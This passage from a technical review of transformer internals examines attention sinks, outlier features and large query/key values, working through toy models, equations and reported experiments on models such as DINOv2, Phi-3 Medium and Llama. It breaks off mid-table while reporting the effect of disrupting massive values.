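$$q_t\cdot k_s=q'_t\cdot k'_s+c\,a\cdot k'_s+c\,b\cdot q'_t+c^2\,a\cdot b.$$

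The last two terms are the same for every token $s$ that the head could read, so they cancel in the softmax. The term $c\,a\cdot k'_s$ remains, and it raises the score of every token with a key that points along $a$, whichever token is reading. A constant channel can therefore give a head default targets, which an attention sink requires. Deleting the channel removes these targets and changes what the head reads.

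In the values, the same constant does much less. Since the attention weights $\alpha_{t,s}$ sum to one,

$$\sum_s \alpha_{t,s}(cw+v'_s)=cw+\sum_s \alpha_{t,s}v'_s.$$

Deleting the channel for the values shifts every token's output by the same vector and changes nothing else. The algebra leaves out the position-dependent rotation and other processing that these models apply to queries and keys. The results in the table are consistent with this. In the first model, deleting the channel for the queries and keys raises perplexity by 265 points, while deleting it for the values raises it by 1.2.

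Mean ablation still raises perplexity by 8% in the first model and 3% in the second, so the channel's small variations seem to have some use. In linear attention without decay, replacing the channel with its mean does a third as much damage as deleting it. "Constant" is a good description of the dominant channel in the softmax models and a less accurate one elsewhere. Fine-tuning can also make outlier dimensions less constant, as Rudman and colleagues found in GPT-2.

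### Two kinds of sink

A sink that attracts attention through a constant key could still supply something useful through its value vector. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* distinguishes two kinds of sink that look identical in a plot of attention weights: no-op sinks, whose value vectors are close to zero, and broadcast sinks, whose value vectors have an ordinary length. A head that attends to a broadcast sink from every position adds roughly the same vector to every token.

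The team's main diagnostic is the length of the sink's value vector relative to the other tokens' value vectors. A short vector is what a no-op requires, because a head can't produce an output near zero by attending to a long one and cancelling it with the rest. Suppose the sink receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the head's output is at most $\delta$ long, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then

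$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}}\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

If the sink receives 95% of the attention, the output is no longer than 0.1, and no value vector is longer than 1, then the sink's value vector can be at most 0.16 long. The other tokens have too little weight to cancel a longer one.

The other diagnostic measures whether all tokens receive the same update. If the rows of a matrix $U$ are the vectors that a head adds to each token, its stable rank is

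$$\mathrm{sr}(U)=\frac{\lVert U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U\rVert_2^2},$$

the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. Updates of (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3) are multiples of one vector and have a stable rank of 1. Two perpendicular updates of equal length have a stable rank of 2. A broadcast sink should combine a value vector of ordinary length with a stable rank near 1.

Neither diagnostic can show that a sink carries content. A head that adds the same vector to every token of every image would also have a stable rank of 1.

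### Swapping sinks between inputs

To test directly whether a sink holds information about its input, the Harvard team copied the sink's value vector from one input, the donor, into another and kept the attention weights unchanged. They first ran this test on small transformers trained on sequences of 32 random vectors, with a separate task for each kind of sink.

In the no-op task, the model has to leave some tokens unchanged and turn the others into zeros. It can use the first token as a sink, since that token is the same in every sequence. After training, tokens that needed no change gave 99.3% of their attention to the sink, and the others gave it 1.2%. The sink's value vector was about 1/125 as long as an ordinary one.

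In the broadcast task, the model has to find the token that lies farthest along a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of it to every token. The chosen token differs from sequence to sequence, so the model can use a sink to solve this task only if the sink carries content. The table gives the mean squared error after changes to the sink (the second-layer sink for the broadcast task). The last column compares the output with the correct result of broadcasting the donor's chosen token.

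| Change to the sink | No-op task | Broadcast task | Broadcast task, donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 1.914 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 3.073 | 3.150 |
| Value from the donor's sink | 0.019 | 1.949 | 0.230 |
| Value from an ordinary donor token | 0.500 | 2.013 | 2.123 |
| Attention to the sink blocked | 0.144 | 2.269 | 2.332 |

The broadcast sink holds information about the text. After the swap, the output is wrong for the original sequence and nearly right for the donor sequence. Swapping in an ordinary token from the donor disturbs the output just as much but doesn't move it towards the donor's answer, so the effect depends on what the sink holds, not only on how much attention it gets.

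The same swap in the first layer reduced the error against the donor's answer only from 1.914 to 1.868, although that layer's head gave 93% of its attention to the chosen token. Heavy attention to a meaningful token isn't enough to show that a head passes on that token's content.

### Sinks in trained image models

A vision transformer usually has a class token in addition to its image patches, and this token's final vector summarises the image. The Harvard team found that in several such models, the class token was the main sink in early layers, while ordinary patches were the main sinks in deeper layers.

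The giant version of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, has both kinds of sink. In its early and middle layers, the sinks' value vectors are mostly less than a fifth of the usual length. A second group in deeper layers has value vectors of ordinary length and a stable rank of about 1.

The team then repeated the swaps and measured how far the final patch vectors moved. For the no-op sinks, the vectors moved little when the team set the sink's value to zero or replaced it with the head's average sink value or a sink value from another image. Substituting an ordinary token's value moved them much more. This is good evidence that these heads use the sink to add almost nothing.

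Setting the value of the broadcast sinks to zero changed the patch vectors substantially, so later layers do receive something from them. But replacing it with the head's average sink value, or with a sink value from another image, did far less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B show the same pattern, since the model needs a large value but can use the average one. The team concludes that, in the heads they tested, the broadcast vector is largely the same for every image.

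A broadcast sink in a real model may therefore act mostly as a bias that the head can apply in varying amounts. The swaps did cause small changes, so some of the vector may still depend on the image. The toy task shows that a sink can carry content when the training task requires it, but not that sinks in trained models usually do.

### Registers

The idea that these tokens hold useful content came from an earlier finding in image models. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2024), Darcet and colleagues found that some patches in large vision transformers had unusually long vectors, often in uninformative areas such as plain background. These vectors held less information about the patch itself than ordinary vectors, but more about the whole image. They inferred that the model was reusing uninformative patches to store global information. When they added a few extra tokens with no image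 content, called registers, the long vectors appeared in the registers instead of the patches.

The Harvard team found that registers absorb most of the sinks in DINOv2 but don't change what the sinks do. Most sinks on registers have short value vectors, and a smaller group has value vectors of ordinary length with a stable rank near 1. Darcet and colleagues measured global information in a token's vector, but a head doesn't necessarily copy that information, because its value matrix may extract only the part of the vector that is the same in every image.

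Registers still seem to help with tasks that need detail about each patch. The Harvard team trained image models with three random seeds, with and without four registers:

| Measure | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at naming the main object | 69.4% | 69.3% |
| Overlap with correct regions, ADE20K | 0.166 | 0.187 |
| Overlap with correct regions, Pascal VOC | 0.438 | 0.499 |

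The last two measures score how well a simple classifier can label every part of an image from the patch vectors. The results fit the idea that registers leave patches free to represent their own part of the image, but they don't show what the registers hold.

### Which sinks in a language model could hold content

Image models are a poor guide to the most common sink in language models, the first token. Every patch in a vision transformer can attend to the whole image and gather information about it, but the first token of a text can attend only to itself, so its vector can't summarise the text that follows. In models that start every text with the same marker, this vector is also the same for every text. A head can vary how much of the vector it adds, but the vector's direction can't contain information about a particular text.

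Sinks later in a text don't have this restriction. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Graph Tokens Sink*, looked for them in graph language models. These language models also receive a network, such as papers linked by citations, as special tokens that are supposed to hold information.

Zhang and colleagues studied two models that represent part of a graph as tokens, LLaGA and TEA-GLM, both built on Llama-family models. LLaGA uses one token for the paper in question and one for each of a sample of its neighbours, with padding tokens where there are too few neighbours. TEA-GLM uses a separate network to compress the neighbourhood into five tokens. In both models, a few graph tokens had extreme values in a few channels. Zhang and colleagues call these graph sink tokens, but define them by their activations rather than by the attention they receive. In TEA-GLM, the sink tokens were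 mostly the first two of the five, and the later tokens often received more attention.

They then removed the two graph tokens with the largest activations and compared the result with that of removing two random graph tokens that weren't sinks. The table gives accuracy at assigning papers to their subject areas.

| Model | Papers | Intact | Two strongest sinks removed | Two other tokens removed |
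|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | Computer-science preprints | 77.0% | 77.0% | 74.4% |
| LLaGA | Cora | 88.4% | 88.0% | 80.5% |
| LLaGA | PubMed | 94.6% | 95.0% | 89.2% |
| TEA-GLM | Computer-science preprints | 56.7% | 56.7% | 44.4% |
| TEA-GLM | Cora | 13.3% | 13.0% | 12.8% |
| TEA-GLM | PubMed | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Removing the sinks never lowered the score by more than half a point, so they aren't the main carriers of the graph's information. This was almost certain for LLaGA, because its two strongest sinks were always padding tokens, which don't represent any paper, and the token for the paper in question was never a sink. TEA-GLM is a fairer test because all five of its tokens come from the graph, but it used them noticeably only for the preprints. That one comparison is strong, with a loss of 12 points versus none from removing the sinks.

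The contrast mostly disappears when the task is to predict whether two papers are linked. With LLaGA on the preprints, removing the sinks and removing other tokens each lowered the score by 0.6 points. With TEA-GLM on PubMed, removing the sinks lowered it slightly more than removing other tokens did (1.7 points versus 0.9).

Zhang and colleagues also examined what TEA-GLM's graph tokens held by multiplying their vectors at each layer by the model's output matrix, which converts a vector into word predictions. From about layer 20, the most common prediction at the two sink positions was "paper" on all three datasets, though with low probability. Every input in these datasets is a paper, so this would help the model recognise the kind of data but not tell one paper from another.

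### Secondary sinks in reasoning models

Some reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, develop attention sinks deep inside these texts. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls them secondary sinks. Primary sinks, such as the first token, appear in the early layers and last through the rest of the network. In DeepSeek-14B, tokens at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768 became sinks only at layer 22. Secondary sinks lasted 2 to 22 layers and received less attention than the first token, but still a significant share.

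Among the 11 model families that Wong and colleagues examined, secondary sinks appeared in the Qwen models and models built on them, but not in Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or CodeLlama. They were weak or absent in small Qwen2 base models and more common in versions trained further on mathematics. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that secondary sinks support reasoning, but the comparison shows only a correlation, and they do not establish how the sinks affect the generated text.

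The limited evidence about their content suggests that they hold a constant too. At layer 22 of DeepSeek-14B, the feed-forward block received vectors that had little in common with the first token's vector, but its outputs pointed almost exactly in the first token's direction. When Wong and colleagues passed several perpendicular components of the inputs through the block one at a time, it mapped them all to that same direction. Most of the differences between these inputs were gone from the block's output.

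The value vectors of secondary sinks also become shorter than those of ordinary tokens, much like those of a no-op sink. But these findings don't rule out that secondary sinks hold some information about the text. Wong and colleagues count a token as a sink if its vector has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's. A vector at that threshold still has a component perpendicular to the first token's vector, about 31% as long as the vector itself, which could carry such information. Swapping the value vectors of secondary sinks between texts, as the Harvard team did between images, would test this more directly.

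Secondary sinks vary in strength. A token receives more attention and remains a sink for more layers when the feed-forward block writes a vector with a larger norm. In larger models, most secondary sinks fall into a few groups, and the sinks in each group start at the same layer and last for the same number of layers. QwQ-32B has three such groups and Qwen3-14B has six, counting the primary sinks.

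Attention sinks usually fall on tokens with little meaning, but most such tokens never become sinks. In DeepSeek-14B, the vectors of future sinks formed a separate cluster by layer 19, three layers before the sinks appeared. Earlier layers had evidently distinguished these tokens from the rest, even though the tokens received nearly identical vectors once they became sinks.

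## Can outliers mark tokens so that later layers find them?

A vector that is the same in every text can still carry information if only some tokens receive it, just as highlighter ink is useful because it marks only some lines.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that attention sinks mark tokens in this way. (The first author is not the Zhang of the graph study.) They call the mechanism "catch, tag, release", after the way biologists track fish:

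1. **Catch.** In some head, all the tokens in one stretch of text give most of their attention to the same sink.
2. **Tag.** The head adds the sink's value vector, multiplied by its output matrix, to each of these tokens. They now share a component that other tokens lack.
3. **Release.** The tokens keep this component in the residual stream, where a later head can use it to select them.

The last step needs nothing more than ordinary attention. Write $u$ for the tag, $h_s$ for token $s$ without it, and $q$ for the query of a later head with key matrix $W_K$. Leaving out normalisation and position, the score of a tagged token is

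$$q\cdot W_K(h_s+u)=q\cdot W_Kh_s+q\cdot W_Ku.$$

The second term is the same for every tagged token. If it equals 5, it multiplies each tagged token's weight by about 148 relative to the untagged ones. If 20 tokens in a text of 100 are tagged, and all 100 would otherwise receive equal attention, the tagged tokens together receive 97% of it. The first term still depends on each token's content, so the head can also attend to some of the 20 more than others.

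Zhang and colleagues mean this to explain sinks later in a text, such as punctuation. They accept that the first token may act as a bias or as a way to switch heads off, but argue that neither role explains later sinks, because those sinks vary from text to text, unlike a bias, and a head needs only one sink to switch off. This argument assumes that later sinks have a function, but they might have only a cause. If a full stop becomes a sink only because its embedding happens to match the gains in RMSNorm, it needn't do anything that the first token doesn't already do.

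Tagging also requires a broadcast sink, because a no-op sink barely changes the tokens that attend to it. A sink in the middle of a text can tag only later tokens, since earlier ones can't attend to it. The simplest fact a tag can record is therefore that a token comes after some boundary.

### A task that needs a boundary

Zhang and colleagues built a small task around such a boundary. The model receives a list of numbers containing a separator and has to output the average of the numbers after the separator. The separator's position varies between lists, so the model can't learn to read a fixed set of positions.

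Each token has only two channels. The first holds the number and the second holds the tag. A number $x$ starts as $(x,-1)$, and the separator starts as $(0,-s)$, where $s$ is the tag size. The model has two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks or normalisation. In the first layer, queries and keys are simply the tokens' vectors, so the attention scores are dot products:

- A number $x_i$ gives another number $x_k$ a score of $x_ix_k+1$.
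- A number gives an earlier separator a score of $s$.

When $s$ is large, every number after the separator gives it nearly all of its attention. The theorem then uses these weights:

$$W_V^1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_Q^2W_K^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&b\\0&d\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V^2=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

with $d$ positive and $b$ arbitrary. The first value matrix discards the numbers and reverses the sign of the second channel, which gives a number the value $(0,1)$ and the separator the value $(0,s)$. If token $i$ gives the separator a share $a_i$ of its attention, the first layer adds $sa_i+(1-a_i)$ to the token's second channel. For a number, that channel started at −1, so its tag becomes

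$$g_i=-1+sa_i+(1-a_i)=(s-1)\,a_i.$$

A number before the separator can't attend to it, so $a_i=0$ and its tag is exactly zero. The separator attends almost entirely to itself, so the layer adds about $s$ to the separator's initial $-s$, and its tag is also about zero.

In the second layer, the last token $T$ gives token $j$ a score of $(bx_T+dg_T)\,g_j$, which depends on $j$ only through its tag $g_j$. The second value matrix uses only the token's number. If all the numbers after the separator have the same large tag and everything else has a tag of zero, the last token spreads its attention evenly over those numbers and outputs their average. Zhang and colleagues prove that the output approaches the correct average as $s$ grows without limit.

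### Five tokens worked through

Take the sequence 1, 2, separator, 0.5, 1.5, where the correct answer is 1.0, and let $s=10$, $b=0$ and $d=1$.

In the first layer, the last token gives the separator a score of 10. It gives 1, 2, 0.5 and itself scores of 2.5, 4, 1.75 and 3.25. After exponentiation, the separator's score becomes 22,026 and the other four become 12.2, 54.6, 5.8 and 25.8, which add up to 98.3. The separator's share is 22,026/22,125, or 99.6%, and the last token's tag is 9 times that share, or 8.96. The same calculation for 0.5 gives a share of 99.9% and a tag of 8.99.

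With $b=0$ and $d=1$, each score in the second layer is the product of two tags:

| Token | Attention to separator, first layer | Tag | Score from last token, second layer | Attention from last token, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Separator | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 8.99 | 80.58 | 57.5% |
| 1.5 | 99.6% | 8.96 | 80.28 | 42.5% |

The output is 0.575 × 0.5 + 0.425 × 1.5, or about 0.925. The second layer finds exactly the right tokens but weights them unevenly. Their tags differ by 0.034, and the last token's own tag scales this difference up to 0.30, which gives one token 1.35 times the weight of the other.

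A larger tag fixes this, because the separator's share approaches 100% much faster than the multiplication grows. With $s=20$, the two tags differ by about 0.000003 and the output is 1.000.

How large the tag must be depends on the numbers. If the last number is 4 instead of 1.5, it gives itself a score of 4 × 4 + 1 = 17 in the first layer, more than a separator with $s=10$ can match:

| Tag size $s$ | Output, last number 1.5 (correct: 1.0) | Output, last number 4 (correct: 2.25) |
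|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.925 | 1.485 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 2.248 |

At $s=10$, the number 4 attends to itself and gets almost no tag, so in the second layer it reads all five tokens nearly equally. At $s=20$, 4 gets a tag of 18.1 and 0.5 gets 19.0, and the second layer is so sensitive that it reads only 0.5. The mechanism needs a large outlier, which is how Zhang and colleagues link outlier features to attention sinks.

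The outlier in this model only partly matches the two usual categories, outlier dimensions and massive activations. If the separator comes early in the list, most tokens end up with a large value in the second channel, as with an outlier dimension, but if it comes late, only a few do. The separator's own large value disappears after the first layer, whereas a massive activation in a model like LLaMA2-7B stays in place for most of the network.

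### Sufficient but not necessary

The first version of the paper claims that tasks like averaging "necessitate" the mechanism, but its theorem proves only that the mechanism is sufficient, by assuming a particular set of weights and showing that they solve the task in the limit. A proof of necessity would have to show that every set of weights that solves the task produces a sink and tags.

A model can get the answer without marking any token, for example by subtraction. In the example, all the numbers add up to 5, and those before the separator add up to 3. That leaves 2 for the two numbers after the separator, so their average is 1. A transformer that can count tokens and has feed-forward blocks could approximate this calculation. The two-layer model in the theorem lacks both, but real language models have them.

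Zhang and colleagues corrected the claim in a later version, *Attention Sinks* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, NeurIPS 2025). They describe a minimal problem that the mechanism can solve, and report that the mechanism emerges when they train a model on it. This is better evidence than the theorem alone, since training may never reach the weights that the theorem shows to exist. However, they designed the problem with the mechanism in mind.

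The model in the theorem would also need changes to separate several stretches of text. In the sequence 1, separator, 0.5, separator, 1.5, with $s=20$, the last token splits its attention equally between the two separators. Because the separators have the same value vector, the last token gets the same tag as it would with only one separator, and so does 0.5. The model therefore outputs 1.0, the average of 0.5 and 1.5, although only 1.5 comes after the second separator. To tell the second stretch from the first, the model would need separators with different value vectors, and a prompt with five worked examples would need about five such separators.

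### Two sinks in Phi-3 Medium

Zhang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in a real language model by running a prompt through Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. In one head of layer 3, two sinks each receive most of the attention from a group of later tokens. The head's output has an unusually large channel on the tokens that attended to a sink, apparently copied from the sink.

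They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and coloured each token by its position along the top two or three directions. Tokens that had attended to the same sink got similar colours. They found a similar grouping in the vectors that enter the feed-forward block of layer 17. An appendix has measurements on other prompts, including some that ask for step-by-step reasoning.

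The grouping in layer 3 follows almost entirely from how attention is computed. A head that gives nearly all its attention to one token outputs approximately that token's value vector, so tokens that attend to the same sink must get similar outputs. Beyond this, the plot shows that the two sinks had different value vectors, at least one of which wasn't negligible.

The grouping in layer 17 is more interesting, but it has other possible explanations. Tokens that attend to the same sink tend to be neighbours, and neighbouring tokens often share a topic and have similar positions. Other heads in the 14 layers in between could have made them similar for those reasons. Even if the similarity comes from the tag, the plot doesn't show that any later head uses it, so Zhang and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that the model "has utilized the tags".

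Massive activations also make it hard to mark tokens distinctly. RMSNorm makes all spike tokens in a model such as Llama 2 7B nearly identical, so a head gets nearly the same value vector from each of them. If a head attends to the first token from one stretch of text and to a full stop from the next, it would add almost the same vector to both stretches, and a later head could barely tell them apart.

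Two sinks can therefore provide clearly different tags only if at least one of them is not a typical spike token at that depth. Phi-3's two sinks evidently differed in the early layer 3. If that is typical, the best places to look for tags are layers without massive activations and sinks that lack them, such as sinks that arise from an ordinary match between queries and keys. Tagging would then also be less closely connected to the largest outliers.

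Zhang and colleagues suggest that tagging might explain rank collapse, the tendency of token vectors to become confined to a few directions as attention layers accumulate. This is nearly the opposite of the proposal that sinks protect tokens from mixing. But mixing shrinks the differences between tokens, whereas a shared tag can make tokens look alike without changing those differences. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (5, 5) to both gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), which have a similarity of 0.98, but the difference between the two vectors is unchanged.

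### Pruning away the sinks

Plots of attention and clusters can only show a correlation, so Zhang and colleagues also pruned the model, setting many of its weights to zero.

The theorem motivates the use of pruning. Each of its weight matrices has rank 1, so it can be written as $uv^\top$. Such a matrix takes the dot product of its input with $v$ and scales $u$ by the result. If real models produce sinks in the same way, their attention matrices should contain a very important low-rank part. This part may consist of many small weights that matter only together, so a method that keeps only some individual weights could destroy it.

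OATS, a method that Zhang and Papyan had published in 2024, keeps such a part deliberately. It approximates each weight matrix as

$$W\approx S+UV^\top,$$

where $S$ is mostly zeros and $UV^\top$ has low rank. Wanda and SparseGPT, two older methods, have no separate low-rank term. Zhang and colleagues compressed Phi-3 Medium by 50% with each method and ran three comparisons:

- **Without the low-rank term.** In one head of layer 2, the original model and the OATS model both had clear sinks. The sinks vanished when Zhang and colleagues removed the low-rank terms from that layer's query, key and value matrices.
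- **Different pruning methods.** In one head of layer 36, the original model and the OATS model shared a sink that was missing after pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT.
- **Few-shot learning.** They tested the compressed models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, with zero to five solved examples in the prompt. All three methods gave similar accuracy without examples. The advantage of OATS grew as the number of examples increased, and the SparseGPT model didn't improve with examples at all.

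Zhang and colleagues interpret the last result as support for tagging, because a model has to keep the examples in its prompt separate to learn from them. In their view, pruning that destroys the sinks also destroys the tags, so the model can no longer keep the examples separate.

The first comparison is good evidence that the low-rank part of these matrices is needed for the sinks in that head. But OATS fits $S$ and $UV^\top$ together, so $S$ alone is a poor approximation of the original matrix, and removing any important part of the query and key matrices could disturb the attention pattern. A useful control would be to remove a different low-rank part of the same size and check whether the sinks remain.

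The inference from sinks to few-shot learning is weaker. Pruning half of a model's weights changes every layer, and the three methods choose those weights differently. One method might happen to preserve the heads that copy answers from earlier examples, or might cause errors that build up less over a long prompt. Either would produce a gap that widens with the number of examples, whether or not tags are involved. The few-shot results also don't match the sinks perfectly. The models pruned with Wanda and SparseGPT both lost the sink in layer 36, but Zhang and colleagues single out only the SparseGPT model as unable to benefit from examples.

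### Tags and the truth of a statement

The later version of the paper adds the stronger claim that the tags carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. Zhang and colleagues base this claim on probes they trained, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input.

If so, the tag is more than a fixed mark, because a vector that is identical in every text can indicate where a boundary lies but not whether a statement is true. At least two explanations could reconcile the claims. The sink's value vector could vary with the statement, so that the tag itself carries content. Or the vectors could be fixed while the choice of sink, or the amount of attention a token gives it, depends on the statement. In the second case, the information comes from the attention pattern and the sink only makes it visible to later layers.

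A related result makes the second possibility plausible. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that predicts whether a model is hallucinating, using only scores computed from attention maps. Even so, the classifier relies most on sinks whose value vectors have large norms. The amount of attention a sink receives is therefore most informative when the sink writes something substantial to the stream. These are the sinks that could tag tokens, although the model itself may not use the signal that the classifier uses.

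The same limitation applies to the truth probes. Suppose a tag contains 1 in some channel when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, and every later weight matrix multiplies that channel by zero. A probe would be right every time, but deleting the channel would not change the model's behaviour. Probes can also often read truth from a language model's ordinary hidden vectors, so the tags are special only if they hold this information in a form that other parts of the stream don't, or if later layers get it from the tags.

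Zhang and colleagues also studied reasoning models, where the mechanism spans more heads than in ordinary models and explains more of the variance in the token vectors. This may be because a long chain of reasoning has more stretches to keep apart, but the increase in variance explained could also occur if the sinks simply write longer vectors. The secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found in reasoning models are obvious candidates for marking these stretches because they arise in the middle of a text. But their vectors nearly match the first token's direction, so they have the same difficulty as spike tokens in supplying distinct tags.

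The other extension is to models with query-key normalisation, which rescales queries and keys to a fixed length before comparing them. Zhang and colleagues found sinks just as prevalent in these models, even though a key can no longer get a high score just by being long.

A short calculation makes this less surprising. With 128 dimensions per head and gains of 1, the highest possible score is $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3, which occurs when a query and a key point in the same direction. In a text of 100 tokens where the others have scores of 0, a sink with that score receives 99.9% of the attention. Even with a cosine similarity of 0.5, it receives 74%. A sink's key therefore needs to point in the right direction but doesn't need to be long. The weights in the theorem would not work unchanged in a model of this type, because they rely on the separator having a longer vector than the numbers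 to attract attention. The normalisation doesn't apply to value vectors, so it doesn't limit the size of a tag.

### Moving a tag by hand

The most direct test of the account would be to change only the tags. A researcher could compute the vector $u$ that a sink adds through one head, subtract it from some of the tokens that received it, and add it to others that didn't. That head's attention pattern and the rest of each token's vector would stay the same. If later heads select tokens by this tag, their attention should move with it.

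In the averaging model, we can calculate exactly how changing a tag should affect the output. With $s=20$, the numbers 0.5 and 1.5 both have a tag of about 19, and the output is their average, 1.0. Giving the same tag to the number 2, which comes before the separator, should raise the output to 1.33, the average of all three numbers. Removing the tag from 0.5 instead should raise it to 1.5.

An experiment on a language model would need controls. Because of RMSNorm, adding any large vector to a token weakens the rest of its representation. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from this weakening. The experiment should also check that a change in attention changes the model's behaviour. For example, a prompt could contain two sets of worked examples that follow different rules, with each set tagged by its own sink. If the model uses the tags to keep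 the sets apart, swapping the tags should make it apply the other rule to a new question.

The experiments on DINOv2 come fairly close to testing whether later layers use a sink's tag to select tokens. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value vector removes its tag from every token that attended to it. But this can't separate the effect of losing a tag from the effect of losing a bias. To test for selection, an experiment has to remove the vector from some of those tokens and keep it on others.

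In *Let That Sink In*, an informal research post, He and Liu (2025) halved the attention that tokens gave to the sink in every layer, which also halved how much of the sink's value vector each token received. The sink pattern disappeared. They conclude that tokens have to accumulate updates in the sink's direction for later layers to keep attending to the sink.

If this explanation is right, a shared vector from a sink affects attention in later layers, which is part of what the tagging account requires. Some of the effect may be more direct, because halving the attention to a sink also makes it less of a sink by any attention-based measure. In this explanation, the vector acts through the queries, making tokens attend to the sink again. A tag that helps with retrieval also has to act through the keys, so that a later head attends to the tagged tokens themselves.

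## Do large values in queries and keys help a model retrieve from its prompt?

The outliers discussed so far are in the residual stream, but the queries and keys that attention heads compute from it also have large values. Jin and colleagues claim that a model relies on these "massive values" much more for using information in its prompt (contextual knowledge) than for recalling facts stored in its weights (parametric knowledge). Their results are striking, but the experiment doesn't distinguish an effect on retrieval from an effect on attention in general.

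### Why slow rotation suits a large value

Most open language models represent the distance between tokens with rotary position encoding (RoPE). RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow a little further for every position in the text. In a head with $d$ entries, pair $i$ turns by

$$\theta_i=b^{-2i/d}$$

radians per token, where the base $b$ is often 10,000. If a query comes $p$ tokens after a key, pair $i$ contributes

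$$\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_i\rVert\cos(\phi_i-\theta_i p)$$

to their dot product, where $\phi_i$ is the angle from the query's arrow to the key's arrow before rotation.

With 128 entries, the fastest pair turns by one radian (57°) per token, while the slowest needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. Suppose the query and key arrows are both 10 long and start out aligned. Their contribution then depends on distance as follows:

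| Distance in tokens | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest pair | 100 | 54 | −99 | 86 | −73 |
| Slowest pair | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

A large value in a fast pair raises or lowers a token's score according to its exact distance, regardless of what the token means. This helps a head that always attends to the previous token, but not one that has to find a name somewhere in a long prompt. In a slow pair, a large value contributes almost the same amount at any distance.

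In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) measured the average length of each pair in Google's Gemma 7B. In every layer, the slow pairs of the queries and keys were much longer than the fast ones. The value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, had no such pattern. The researchers suspect that the slow pairs carry meaning, but they prove that these pairs can't do so reliably over very long texts, because even a slow rotation eventually adds up. When they removed the slowest rotations from 2-billion-parameter models, performance improved.

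A small controlled experiment supports the idea that RoPE causes this preference. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, trained an attention head to look up values by their keys, with and without RoPE. With RoPE, the fast entries were small after training, and removing them barely affected the loss. Without RoPE, neither effect appeared.

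### Which pairs hold the largest values

Jin and colleagues take the square root of the summed squares of each query or key entry over all tokens, and call the entry massive if the result is more than five times the average for its head. They found concentrated massive values in every RoPE model they examined, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and in none of the four model families without RoPE. The values form two matching clusters, one in each half of the head, as expected if they belong to the pairs of entries that RoPE rotates together.

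The paper's closest comparison is between GPT-Neo, which has neither RoPE nor these clusters of large values, and GPT-NeoX, which has both. The paper describes RoPE as the only difference between the two architectures, but the trained models also differ in size. The evidence that RoPE causes the clusters is good, but training one large model with and without RoPE would be a more direct test. The pattern looks the same before and after RoPE's rotation, so the large values come from training rather than from the rotation itself.

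Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found the same large values independently and predicted which pairs would hold them. He starts from pairs whose contribution stays below its starting value at every distance up to the context length $p_{\max}$. Such a pair can't complete a full turn, so

$$\theta_i<\frac{2\pi}{p_{\max}}.$$

The contribution also has to fall at first, and the rotation must end before it climbs back to its starting value, which requires

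$$\phi_i>\pi+\frac{p_{\max}\theta_i}{2}.$$

About 30% of the pairs in Phi-1, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite are slow enough to meet the first condition. These slow pairs include 92–97% of the pairs whose average key arrow is at least 6 long, and 99–100% of those whose average key arrow is at least 9 long. Most of these outliers also meet the second condition, but the share is lower (66–88% with the cutoff at 6).

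Researchers only partly understand how these values are connected to the residual stream. Llama 2 7B has no learned biases in its query and key matrices, so a component shared by all its keys must come from something its tokens' normalised vectors share. An outlier dimension is an obvious candidate, since Nazari and colleagues found that a nearly constant residual channel acts as a bias for queries and keys. Massive activations can't be the general cause, because the large query and key values appear in the first layer, before massive activations do.

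### Disrupting the large values

Jin and colleagues tested what the massive values do by replacing each one, in both queries and keys, with the average of all entries in the layer's queries or keys. They did this only while the model read its prompt, then let it write its answer normally. As a control, they replaced the smallest entries instead.

Five of their ten datasets test the use of the prompt. Two contain maths problems (GSM8K and AQUA), one contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative (IMDB), one contains puzzles about inequalities, and one asks for a passkey, a number hidden in irrelevant text. The other five contain true-or-false questions about facts, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the disruption:

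| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| AQUA | 63.8 → 16.5 | 53.5 → 9.7 | 56.7 → 19.7 |
| Passkey, up to 128 tokens | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 9 |
| Passkey, up to 1,024 tokens | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
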